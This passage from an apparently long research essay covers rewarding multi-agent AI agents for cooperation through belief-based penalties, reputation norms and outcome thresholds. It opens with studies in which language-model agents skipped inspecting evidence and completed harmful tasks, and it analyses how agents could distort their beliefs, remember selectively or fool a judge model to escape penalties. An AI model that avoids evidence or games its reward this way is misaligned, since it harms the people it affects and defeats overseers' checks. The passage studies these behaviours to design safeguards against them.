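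| Model | Inspected when free | Inspected at a cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% |

Much of this could simply be models saving points. If every undetected problem caused a failure, spending 60 points on an inspection would be worthwhile only when the chance of a problem was above 40%. Tafveez also tested whether models avoid evidence because it would oblige them to act. When inspection was free, a duty to fix any problem, combined with possible delay or cancellation, reduced o3's inspection rate to 40%. With the duty but no threat of cancellation, the rate was 86%. None of the models' stated reasons for skipping inspection amounted to wanting to stay ignorant, but Tafveez also found that stated reasons often left out what had changed a decision.

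*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary computer programs. When the fact that made a task harmful was in an email the task didn't require them to open, the agents opened it in at most 6% of runs and did the harm in more than 90%. They stopped in eight of the nine runs in which they opened the email. Both studies are direct evidence that models often fail to look, but neither trained models with a reward for ignorance.

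### Sincere belief and reasonable belief

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford argues that sincerity doesn't excuse a convenient belief. In his example, a shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He has doubts about its condition, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and storms, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and puts aside his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because his evidence gave him no right to that belief. He adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

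The shipowner avoids an inspection and dwells on the voyages that went well, which are two of the ways described above to reach a convenient belief. A penalty based on his belief would not apply, because he believes the ship is safe. A penalty based on the facts would not apply if the ship happened to arrive. Only a penalty based on the evidence would apply whether or not the ship arrived.

English law uses both standards for self-defence. If someone injures a person they wrongly took for an attacker, a criminal court judges them on the facts as they honestly believed them, even if the belief was unreasonable. Its unreasonableness matters only as evidence that they may not have held it. In a civil claim for damages, the mistake must be reasonable as well as honest, as the House of Lords held in *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008). One reason for the difference is that criminal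 law punishes guilt, while civil law also has to protect the person who was hurt. A training penalty is closer to the civil case, because the designer wants to protect cooperators and doesn't need to decide whether the agent deserves blame.

In training, a penalty can teach an agent to appreciate evidence it would otherwise misread. If it loses points whenever it reads too much into a "defected" signal, it learns to read the signal better. This weakens the objection that an agent can't act on evidence it doesn't appreciate. The objection does have force when the question is whether to blame the agent. A doctor who doesn't know that a rash signals an allergy, for example, gets no guidance from the instruction to do what the rash supports.

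If evidence never reaches the agent, as with camera footage that only the auditor can see, the agent can't learn to use it in a particular round. The standard should therefore cover the signals the agent received and those it could have obtained with reasonable effort.

### Keeping the belief away from the reward

The simplest safeguard is to train the belief module, the part of the network that produces b, only on prediction. In a simulator, the designer knows the partner's real moves and can train the module to predict them from the signals. The designer then freezes the module so that later rewards can't change it. Vinitsky and colleagues also stopped training their punishment classifier after a fixed period, though for a different reason.

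A frozen module goes out of date. If it learned that partners cooperate half the time and they now cooperate 90% of the time, it still gives b = 0.1 after an observed defection, and the agent wrongs cooperators just as a self-deceived agent would. The designer can instead keep training the module on prediction and block only the gradient from the reward, but this requires verifying some moves after deployment. The agent must not choose which moves to verify, because it could verify only the defections.

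The module's training must also lead it to represent the partner's move. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict future observations will track a hidden fact only if some later observation could reveal it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* uses the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer to show the danger of relying on an inaccurate model. The agent can't change a frozen module, but it can look for situations in which the module is wrong, much as the agents in the partner-choice experiment sought out defectors.

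Another safeguard is to have a separate system hold the belief that sets the penalty, so the agent can't change its reward by changing its own beliefs. This works only if the separate system receives the raw signals. If it relies on the agent's summary of past rounds, the agent can still increase its reward by remembering selectively.

The judge should not read the agent's explanations either. Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of their small model to check whether answers followed the written principles. As training went on, there were more cases in which the copy caught a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A larger model was fooled in at most two of about 60 cases.

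A copy of the agent is a poor choice for this job because it may share the agent's bias. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* similarly observes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. Everitt and colleagues identify a drawback of separation. An agent that shares its observations with the reward function harms itself by corrupting them, since it needs them to act, but it loses nothing by blocking a sensor that only the reward function uses.

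### Paying for accuracy

If the penalty must depend on the agent's own belief, the designer can add a reward for being right. A log score adds w × ln(b) when the partner turns out to have cooperated and w × ln(1 − b) when it turns out to have defected, where b is the agent's stated probability that the partner cooperated and w is a weight. Both terms are negative, and the loss is very large when the agent was confident and wrong. The agent gets the best average score by stating the probability it actually believes.

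After the usual cooperator's observed defection, the honest belief is 0.5. Reporting a lower b costs the agent, on average, an extra

(w/2) × ln(1 / (4b(1 − b)))

In return the agent can defect for a gain of 1 − 3b. Honesty is the better choice if the cost is at least as large as the gain for every b below 1/3, so that

w ≥ (1 − 3b) / (½ ln(1 / (4b(1 − b))))

At b = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.7/0.51, or about 1.4. A weight of 1.4 isn't enough, because a smaller distortion is penalized less relative to its size. The right-hand side peaks near b = 0.22, at 0.34/0.188, so the weight has to be at least about 1.8. With a weight of 1, the agent would do best to report 0.14 and defect.

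The required weight changes a great deal with the situation. Each row below changes one or two things from the case just worked out.

| Situation | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| Usual cooperator, truth known after every round | 1.8 |
| Truth known in a random tenth of rounds | 18 |
| A second sensor, also wrong one time in ten, in place of the truth | 3.1 |
| Partner cooperates 85% of the time | 6.1 |
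| Threshold rule, partner cooperates 91% of the time | About 590 |

With the partner that cooperates 85% of the time, the honest belief is 0.39, so a small distortion is enough to make defecting more rewarding than cooperating. Under the threshold rule, moving b from 0.53 to 0.5 removes the whole penalty and barely reduces accuracy, so a log score is not a practical defence there.

The score also works only if the truth, or at least an independent reading, becomes available later. If the scorer checks the belief against the agent's own record, the record shows a defection after every "defected" signal. The agent would then score best by reporting b = 0, which also removes the penalty, so the accuracy score would reward the bias it was supposed to prevent.

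Even when the truth is available, a weight of 1.8 doesn't make every belief honest. When the honest belief is 0.1 and defecting already earns the higher reward, the agent does best to report about 0.04, which shrinks its penalty further. The score can also affect conduct, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent suggests. An honest agent loses about 0.32 points a round to the score with the usual cooperator and nothing with a partner that always defects, because that partner is perfectly predictable. In this game the payoffs from cooperation outweigh the difference, but an agent that learned from the moral reward and the score alone would have another reason to prefer defectors. The designer can avoid this by using the score only to train the belief module, not to reward the agent's moves.

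### Charging for avoidable ignorance

To stop the agent from avoiding information, the designer can subtract points whenever it could have looked and didn't. This penalty has to exceed what the agent gains by not looking, which is 0.48 points in the example with the second sensor and the threshold rule. If the scorer uses the agent's record and doesn't punish unseen defections, an agent that never looks gains 0.82 points a round over one that always looks, so the penalty must be larger. Similarly, criminal courts in many countries treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it.

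To penalize avoidable ignorance, the scorer must be able to distinguish it from unavoidable ignorance. A robot shouldn't be penalized when its view is blocked, but this exemption lets a robot escape the penalty by learning to stand behind a pillar. An agent can also look without learning anything, for example by pointing its camera at its partner after the move is over. And if the agent would cooperate whatever it saw, the penalty makes it spend effort on information it doesn't need.

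Making it easier to look may work better than a charge. In Tafveez's experiment, all four models inspected every time when inspecting cost nothing and created no obligations. For people, Vu similarly recommends making the ethical option the default, and warns that strong moral framing may encourage wilful ignorance. The designer of an artificial agent can deliver the signal automatically before every move, so that the agent would have to act to avoid it.

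Provocation needs a different remedy, because an agent that provokes its partner into defecting is right to believe that the partner defected. The rule must also depend on what the agent did before the defection. The standing rule from contrite tit for tat does this, so a partner's justified retaliation doesn't permit the agent to defect. But the designer must also list the provocations that count as breaches, including acts that aren't moves in the game, such as blocking a doorway.

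## Basing the reward on reputation

An agent can't lower its penalty by changing its own beliefs if the penalty depends on a reputation that others maintain. The rule becomes "do not defect against an agent in good standing", with the same penalty ξ. The agent can follow this rule without having seen its partner's last move or met the partner before.

Basing the reward on reputation still requires someone to have seen an agent's past actions, because a reputation can reflect only what was observed. The designer also needs a rule for how an agent's reputation changes after each action, which the literature calls an assessment rule or a social norm. This rule needs as much care as the penalty, because it determines whom the agents may defect against.

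### What happens to an agent that refuses to help

Suppose B is in bad standing and A refuses to help it, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means A defects. A has followed the rule, but its own standing may fall, depending on the norm.

Under image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998, cooperating improves an agent's standing and defecting harms it, whoever the partner was. A therefore falls into bad standing for refusing B, even though the rule allows it, and the next agent to meet A may defect against it without penalty. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, A gains one point by refusing B and loses three when the next agent refuses A. A does better to help B unless it discounts the future heavily.

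If refusing to help a defector lowers an agent's score, agents that help everyone do better than agents that refuse defectors, because they keep perfect scores. Once these unconditional helpers are common, defectors can exploit them, as Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) describe in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*.

The cooperator rule has the same flaw once agents change partners, because it classifies a partner only by its last move. An agent that has just retaliated against a habitual defector looks the same as one that has just exploited a cooperator.

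Standing rules avoid this by taking B's standing into account. In 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa published a search of all norms in which standing is either good or bad and A's new standing depends on A's act, B's standing and A's earlier standing. Eight of these norms, known as the "leading eight", could maintain cooperation and resist defectors when each was paired with a rule for when to help. Under all eight, an agent earns good standing by helping someone in good standing and bad standing by refusing to, and an agent in good standing keeps it after refusing someone in bad standing.

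The leading eight differ in how they treat other dealings with agents in bad standing. The table shows A's new standing after it meets B, under image scoring and three of the eight.

| Norm | Good A refuses B | Bad A refuses B | Good A helps B | Bad A helps B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
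| Consistent standing | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Stern judging lowers A's standing for helping B, so it discourages forgiveness. Simple standing leaves A free to help or refuse, as the cooperator rule does when a partner has defected.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone holds the same opinion of every agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this as a central authority issuing a verdict that the whole population adopts. In another version, a single observer spreads the verdict. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (2024) suggests that this may have been close to the truth when news was rare and small parties of travellers carried it.

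Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own opinion of every other agent. If two observers each misread one act in ten, they disagree about an act whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

Stern judging makes such disagreements spread. If A wrongly thinks B is bad and refuses to help, an observer who thinks B is good will lower A's standing, even though A followed the rule based on its own opinion of B. Suppose everyone starts in good standing and follows the rule, and each observer judges an agent on a different act, with a 10% chance of misreading it. After the first judgements, 90% of opinions are good, so two agents agree about a third with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the next round, an observer approves of A if it agrees with A about the partner and reads the act correctly, or if it disagrees and misreads the act. The share of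 good opinions is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 76%. Over later rounds it falls to 60%, then 52%, and settles at 50%.

At that point, an agent's standing carries no information about its behavior. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) cites an earlier proof that this happens to every strategy under stern judging when opinions are private and errors occur, so even habitual defectors have good standing half the time.

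The same calculation gives the long-run share of good opinions under other norms, when everyone keeps the rule and ε = 0.1.

| Norm | Everyone adopts one observer's verdict | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 91% | 79% |
| Stern judging | 90% | 50% |

These are also the rates of cooperation, because agents help whoever they think is good. Image scoring does equally badly in both columns because, as *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) points out, B's standing doesn't affect the verdict on A, so it doesn't matter whether observers agree about B. Cooperation falls to 50% for the same reason as between two tit-for-tat players. Simple standing tolerates disagreement better because an observer who thinks B is bad approves of A whatever A does.

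These averages can hide large differences between agents, some of whom may, through bad luck, have a bad reputation with almost everyone. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, derive how the share of others who think well of an agent varies across a population.

The calculation also leaves out defectors. Hilbe and colleagues included them in simulations of 50 agents that imitated successful strategies. The agents could choose among three strategies: one of the leading eight, always cooperating, or always defecting. The recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, compared with three times in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Each bystander saw 90% of acts and misread 5% of those it saw.

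Populations used consistent standing 89% of the time when it was available, but simple standing and stern judging less than 1% of the time. Simple standing failed because a defector can regain good standing by defecting against another defector. In a population with equal numbers of simple-standing agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, the simple-standing agents considered 31% of the defectors good. Consistent standing prevents this, but even when agents saw every act, cooperation among agents using it dropped below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%.

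Hilbe and colleagues also studied what happens after a single disagreement, in which one agent thinks badly of one other, if nobody makes further mistakes. Under simple standing, the population always returns to full agreement, in a time roughly proportional to its size. Consistent standing also guarantees recovery, but more slowly. Under stern judging, a population of N agents recovers with probability 1 − 1/N. Otherwise, one agent and all the rest permanently consider each other bad.

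For 50 agents, that is a 98% chance of recovery, after about 175 interactions on average. But recovery requires a period without new errors, and the population never got one in the simulations. About 45 agents watched each interaction and 5% of them misread it, which added more than two new misreadings each time.

Random forgiveness, which helps two players end a feud, doesn't reliably rescue the leading eight.

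### Looking twice and pooling reports

Michel-Mata and colleagues found a remedy that works with private opinions. Under their rule, "look twice, forgive once", each observer watches two of an agent's acts and considers the agent good if at least one was good. As before, helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, and 2% of acts and 2% of assessments went wrong. Once most agents used this rule, more than 99.8% of interactions were cooperative, under both image scoring and stern judging. When observers required both acts to be good, defection took over.

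With ε = 0.1, two independent observations of a cooperator are both wrong 1% of the time, but at least one is wrong 19% of the time. In the calculation above, looking twice and forgiving once raises the share of good private opinions to 99% under image scoring and simple standing, and 98% under stern judging.

Looking twice and forgiving once also makes some exploitation easier. Under image scoring, an agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting falls into bad standing only when the observer misreads its cooperation and correctly reads its defection, which happens 9% of the time. It averages 3.23 points a round, compared with 2.98 for agents that follow the rule. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that agents that cooperate at random can invade a population in which everyone looks twice and forgives once, but that a mixture including some stricter observers can resist them. Under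 stern judging, a few agents that looked twice and forgave once also couldn't spread among defectors.

Observers can instead pool their reports on a single act. If each observer is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority report is wrong 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time with three observers and 0.9% with five. If the agent and the scorer both use the majority report and the partner is the usual cooperator, true violations of the cooperator rule fall from 9% of rounds with one observer to 2.5% with three and 0.8% with five.

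Taking the majority of copied reports doesn't improve accuracy. If one observer is wrong 10% of the time and two others repeat its report, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, even though all three reports agree. Gossip can therefore make agents agree without making them more accurate.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail when information is private may sustain full cooperation when agents share and discuss what they know. But if an agent and its scorer use the same reputation records, they also share any errors in them. In training, the scorer should therefore use the moves agents actually made, or at least reports from different observers.

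An agent can use its own dealings with a partner as another independent report. In the simulations from *Reputation or personal experience?*, cooperation was more resilient when agents could use both reputation and experience.

Reputation has an advantage when nobody sees an act, because the agent's standing can stay as it was. Kim and Murase found that this leaves the conditions for stable cooperation unchanged. If observers see only one act in four, a defection is a quarter as likely to harm an agent's standing, but the harm lasts four times as long on average. The result doesn't hold if agents know when someone is watching, because they can then cooperate in public and defect in private. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* considers such "hypocritical" strategies.

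### False reports and new identities

Majority votes protect much less well against lies than against random errors. If one of three observers always reports a defection, the majority condemns a cooperator whenever either honest observer makes a mistake. That happens 19% of the time, so the majority is less reliable than one honest observer. With one liar among five observers, the majority condemns a cooperator 5.2% of the time. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, lists the honesty of shared information among the field's open questions.

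The standing rule also gives agents a reason to lie. An agent that falsely reports its next partner as a defector can then defect against that partner without penalty and gain a point. The scorer should therefore ignore an agent's reports about a partner when judging how the agent treated that partner.

An agent with a bad reputation may also be able to take a new identity. If newcomers start in good standing, an agent could defect under a new identity every round and collect four points each time. If newcomers start in bad standing, the agent loses three points in its first round under each new identity, which is more than the one point it gained by defecting. But honest newcomers lose those three points too.

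Under some norms, agents who start in bad standing might never recover. Under "staying", another of the leading eight, an agent in bad standing can recover only by helping someone in good standing. When Hilbe and colleagues started everyone in bad standing under this norm, nobody ever became good, because there was nobody in good standing to help. A designer who controls the system can avoid the problem by preventing agents from changing identity.

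### Agents that learn to use reputations

In all these models, agents choose among ready-made strategies. A learning agent first has to discover that reputations are worth attending to.

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten Q-learning agents that kept changing partners. A central judge applied stern judging to their actual moves and assigned the wrong label one time in 1,000. When the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, the agents cooperated hardly more than under a norm that labelled everyone bad, although evolutionary models had predicted at least 70% cooperation. At ten times, cooperation still reached only about 40%. The difficulty is that a good label brings no benefit when everyone defects, so no agent has a reason to earn one.

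The researchers tried two remedies. First, they seeded the population with agents that always helped partners labelled "good" and refused the rest. When these agents made up 20% of the population, the others reliably learned to cooperate. Second, they gave agents an "introspective" reward, which combined an agent's game payoff with the payoff it would get against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to 75% at most, partly because the agents had to settle on what the labels meant, and some learned to help partners labelled "bad" and refuse those labelled "good". With both remedies, seeding 5% of the population was enough for at least 90% cooperation.

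Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced the central judge with an agent drawn at random for each encounter. These judges also saw the real moves, but they had to learn which labels to assign and received no reward for judging well. With half the population seeded, the learning agents cooperated 30% of the time. Adding the introspective reward raised this to 80%, and the agents settled on image scoring in about three quarters of cases.

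Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got better results from 500 Q-learning agents without either remedy. A central system again assigned the reputations, with no errors in observing moves. The agents learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but all ended up defecting under image scoring. Chiva Gil attributes the improvement over earlier work to the learning algorithm and to how agents represent their situation. Chiva Gil plans to study noisy and dishonest reports.

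No one has to write a norm in the method of Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played against its four neighbours. The neighbours saw its moves correctly and each gave it a score from 0 to 1. Agents learned to give scores that led their neighbours to treat them better, with a penalty for disagreeing with other scorers. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the scores it receives, and its reward is

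βr + (1 − β)Pr

where r is its game payoff and β sets how much of that payoff is safe from its reputation. With β = 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff and one with a reputation of zero keeps 60%.

Basing rewards on reputation produced 98% cooperation in one Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents could see reputations but their rewards didn't depend on them, cooperation was 0%. But in another set of runs, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when a tenth of the agents ignored reputation, and to zero when 30% did.

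The formula also scales losses. An exploited cooperator with a payoff of −1 receives a reward of −1 if its reputation is perfect but only −0.6 if its reputation is zero, so a better reputation makes being exploited worse. Subtracting a fixed penalty instead avoids this.

Ren and colleagues also tested fixed norms on the grid. Image scoring produced up to 80% cooperation, simple standing 52% and stern judging none, almost the reverse of Chiva Gil's results. A designer should therefore test a norm with the learning algorithm and pattern of encounters the agents will have, rather than choosing it from theory alone.

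In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Emergence of cooperation*, the reputation of an agent's neighbours determines how much the agent cares about them. The simulation raises an agent's reputation by a fixed step after each cooperative move and lowers it by the same step after each defection, without error and without anyone observing or judging the agents. If r is the average reputation of an agent's four neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's reward is (1 − r) times its own payoff plus r times its neighbours' average payoff. Like the cooperator rule, this gives an agent more reason to treat others well if they have cooperated.

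The payoffs in this model are 1 + b, 1, 0 and −b. Subtracting 1 from the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and halving the results gives the same game with b = 0.5. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by b and raises its neighbours' average by (1 + b)/4, so it increases the agent's reward when

r > 4b / (1 + 5b)

For b = 0.5, the neighbours' average reputation must exceed 0.57. In the simulations, agents could reach full cooperation up to b = 0.42. Around 0.47, they either mostly cooperated or all defected, depending on the starting conditions, and at higher values they all defected. The payoffs used here are therefore just past the point where cooperation breaks down.

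Zhao and colleagues didn't test misreadings, but a gradual score should withstand them well. If an observer misread one move in ten and the step was 0.1, an agent that always cooperated would still have an average reputation of about 0.99, because the next reading would usually be correct and reverse the error. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* also presents graded reputations as a remedy for private disagreements about reputation. However, a gradual score responds slowly to real defections. With steps of 0.1, an agent that starts with a perfect reputation still has a reputation of 0.5 after defecting five times in a row.

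## Basing the reward on outcomes, or on the agent's own conduct alone

Reputations depend on someone seeing agents' moves. When nobody can see them reliably, a designer can instead base the reward on results, such as what the agent has earned with a partner, or on the agent's own move alone. An agent that judges its partner by results needs many rounds and can mistake bad luck for bad behaviour. Rewarding an agent only for its own move avoids that mistake but leaves the agent open to exploitation.

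### Rewards that need the partner's payoff

Total-welfare and equality rewards use the partner's payoff instead of the partner's last move, but the payoff may be just as hard to see. Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that agents can see each other's payoffs. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* assumes that every agent knows the others' rewards. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) does too, and also assumes that agents see the full state and everyone's actions.

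In the Prisoner's Dilemma, errors about the partner's payoff do little harm. Cooperating raises the total payoff by two points whatever the partner does, from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if it defects. If the scorer misreads the partner's move, it gets the total wrong by the same amount whether the agent cooperates or defects, so the agent still learns to cooperate with everyone. The equality reward favours matching the partner's current move. With a partner that usually cooperates, cooperating earns 0.9 on average and defecting earns 0.1. If the scorer misreads one move in ten, the averages become 0.82 and 0.18, which still favours cooperation.

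Outside a matrix game, there is no table that lists the partner's payoff. Mohamed and colleagues have each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. They tested this in Clean Up, a game in which agents eat apples, but the apples stop growing unless agents also clean a river, which earns no reward. Inequality-averse agents produced more with these estimates than with the true rewards, and the poorest agent earned more than twice as much.

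The same agents stopped cooperating when each saw only part of the map. Their reward estimates were still accurate, but the method also included a guess about every agent's future prospects, which failed when agents saw different areas. Agents that valued the others' gains and used the estimates to weight their learning updates kept cooperating. In another test, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest. Self-referenced estimates still helped the poorest agent, but the agents didn't account for the difference in values when sharing the apples under any method, even with the true rewards.

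This method uses visible conduct in place of a hidden payoff. During training, every agent receives the others' observations and actions, so the method doesn't help when an agent can't see its partner's action.

### Cooperating while results are good

An agent usually sees its own payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) showed how to build a conditional strategy from this payoff alone in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*. The agent cooperates while its average payoff so far is above a threshold, and defects while it is below.

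The agent first needs to know how to cooperate and how to defect, since in most games neither is a single move. Peysakhovich and Lerer train two policies by having agents play copies of themselves. Agents rewarded for the sum of both players' payoffs learn the cooperative policy, and agents rewarded for their own payoff learn the selfish one. The threshold is

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

where ρ_CC is the agent's average payoff when both cooperate, ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates and the partner defects, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. With averages of 3 and 0, an α of 0.5 puts the threshold at 1.5.

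Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two things about the long run. If the partner always follows the cooperative policy, both players' average payoffs approach those of full cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below T, the partner ends up with no more than it would get from mutual defection. The proof needs several conditions:

- For any pair of policies, long-run average payoffs don't depend on where the game started.
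- Any two ways of cooperating fit together, so the players don't also have to agree on how to cooperate.
- The selfish policies are best responses to each other and give both players less than cooperation does.
- Against a cooperator, switching to the selfish policy some of the time doesn't lower the agent's payoff.

The last condition is troubling in a moral rule because it lets the agent make up for bad luck at a cooperator's expense. If bad luck pushes the agent's average below the threshold while its partner is cooperating, the agent defects, collects 4 points instead of 3, and its average recovers. The proof shows that these defections almost certainly stop at some point, but under the cooperator rule each one is a true violation.

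The second guarantee is also incomplete. At a threshold of 1.5, a partner that defects in 49% of rounds leaves the agent with an average of 1.53, so the agent keeps cooperating while the partner averages 3.49. Setting α to 0.05 raises the threshold to 2.85 and limits such a partner to about 3.05, but then even slightly bad luck can put a cooperator below the threshold.

For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer set the threshold by simulation. At each step, they take a low percentile of the agent's total payoff across simulated games between two cooperators, to allow for ordinary bad luck, and blend it with the average total from games against a defector. For games where constant switching would achieve nothing, they also describe a version with a lower threshold for starting to defect and a higher one for stopping.

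### Fishing and Pong

The main test was a game called Fishery. Two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake, and neither can see the other's side. Young fish are worth one point, but those left alone swim across, mature and become worth three points to the other agent. Cooperating means leaving the young fish alone. Agents using the threshold kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

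Training the cooperative policy was harder. Methods that learn by estimating the value of each situation failed in Fishery when the agents had no memory. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect they failed because an agent sees the same thing whether it has just eaten a young fish or let it swim to its partner, although the two situations have very different values for the pair.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then compared this strategy with one they had developed earlier, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018). The earlier agent watches each of its partner's actions and estimates how much the partner expects to gain by departing from the cooperative policy. It adds up these gains and, when the total passes a limit, defects for long enough to cancel them. The agent doesn't have to wait for harm to occur, but it does have to see the partner's actions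 and predict their effects.

The comparison used a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains one point and the other player loses two. In a riskier version, the other player has a 0.1 probability of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is the same. The table shows each strategy's score against a copy of itself, its score against a defector compared with what defecting would score, and how much its partner gains by cooperating with it instead of defecting.

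| Game | Strategy | Against a copy | Against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Ordinary | Judge by own payoff | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary | Judge by partner's actions | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky | Always cooperate | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky | Judge by own payoff | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky | Judge by partner's actions | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

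In the ordinary game, judging by payoffs worked about as well as judging by actions and needed much less computation. In the risky game, a defector could score many times before the agent lost anything, so defecting was to the defector's advantage within the 1,000 steps of play. An outcome-based rule therefore works poorly for harms that are rare but serious.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also acknowledge that their strategy doesn't protect against a partner willing to hurt itself to hurt the agent. They conclude that good agents will have to combine information about outcomes and intentions.

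### How long it takes to tell

The method is a strategy, but a designer can turn it into a moral reward by subtracting ξ whenever the agent defects while its average payoff with that partner is above T. This rule protects a partner with whom the agent has done well over many rounds, whereas the cooperator rule protects a partner that cooperated on its last move.

The number of rounds matters because payoffs are noisy. Suppose a cooperative partner brings the agent 3 points a round on average and a defector 0, with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 3 in each round. The average over n rounds then has a standard deviation of 3/√n. A cooperator's average falls below 1.5 only if it is more than 0.5√n standard deviations below its mean, which becomes less likely as n grows.

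| Rounds before judging | Cooperators misjudged | Points lost to a constant defector while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1 |
| 9 | 7% | 9 |
| 25 | 0.6% | 25 |

Each round the agent waits, it gets 0 from a defector instead of the 1 it would get by defecting too, while the defector gets 4. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of rounds needed for the same accuracy. A sensor that misreads one move in ten is about as accurate after one round as these payoffs are after seven.

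An agent that acts on its running average from the start would defect against a steady cooperator between one and two times on average in the first 25 rounds. If the partner retaliates, the agent's payoff falls further, which reinforces its mistaken judgment of the partner.

A long average causes the opposite problem when a partner changes. After 100 rounds of cooperation, a partner could defect for about 100 more before the agent's overall average fell to 1.5. Averaging only the last 25 rounds would reduce this to about 13 rounds, but the agent would still misjudge cooperators 0.6% of the time, however many rounds they had played.

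The threshold also doesn't account for what the agent already knows about its partner. A threshold halfway between 3 and 0 makes sense if cooperators and defectors are equally common. With a partner that usually cooperates, an agent that combined its payoff with the prior probability of cooperation, 0.9, and faced a belief-weighted penalty would defect only after a payoff below about −7.2. When the partner has cooperated, a payoff that low occurs in about 0.03% of rounds, while a payoff below the simple threshold occurs in 31%.

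### Bad luck and bad intentions

Averaging over rounds removes only temporary bad luck. Suppose a warm season lowers everyone's catch, so that a cooperative partner brings 1 point a round instead of 3. The agent then misjudges that partner more often as it sees more rounds, 57% of the time after one round, 80% after 25 and 95% after 100. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the two players' payoffs when a hidden factor affects both equally, but that again requires seeing the partner's payoff.

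People also hold others responsible for bad luck. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die was likely to give the roller everything, another to split the money evenly, and the third to give the other player everything, but any die could produce any of these results. The choice of die therefore showed what the roller wanted. The other player could then raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $9, at no cost.

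Compared with an even split, a selfish result lowered this response by $4.29 on average, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47. Of the 30 people responding, 14 reacted to both the result and the choice of die, 11 reacted to the result alone, and none reacted to the choice alone. The other five always added $9.

Part of the reaction to results came from wanting to even out the money, since a selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17 when the roller had no choice of die. The reaction was about twice as strong when the roller had some control. Cushman and colleagues suggest that people may react to results out of habits from repeated dealings, where punishing an accident can teach someone to be more careful and a person might lie about their intentions.

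People rely on each other's intentions much more when they interact repeatedly and can see those intentions. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) used the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, but let some players see what their partner had meant to do as well as what their partner did. The table shows how often players cooperated.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
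|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation returned to roughly the level without errors. When a partner's intention and action differed, players responded to the intention 82% of the time. But at the low ratio, an estimated 15% of players used a strategy that counted accidental defections against a partner, and at the high ratio, about 19% forgave a partner who had meant to defect but cooperated by accident.

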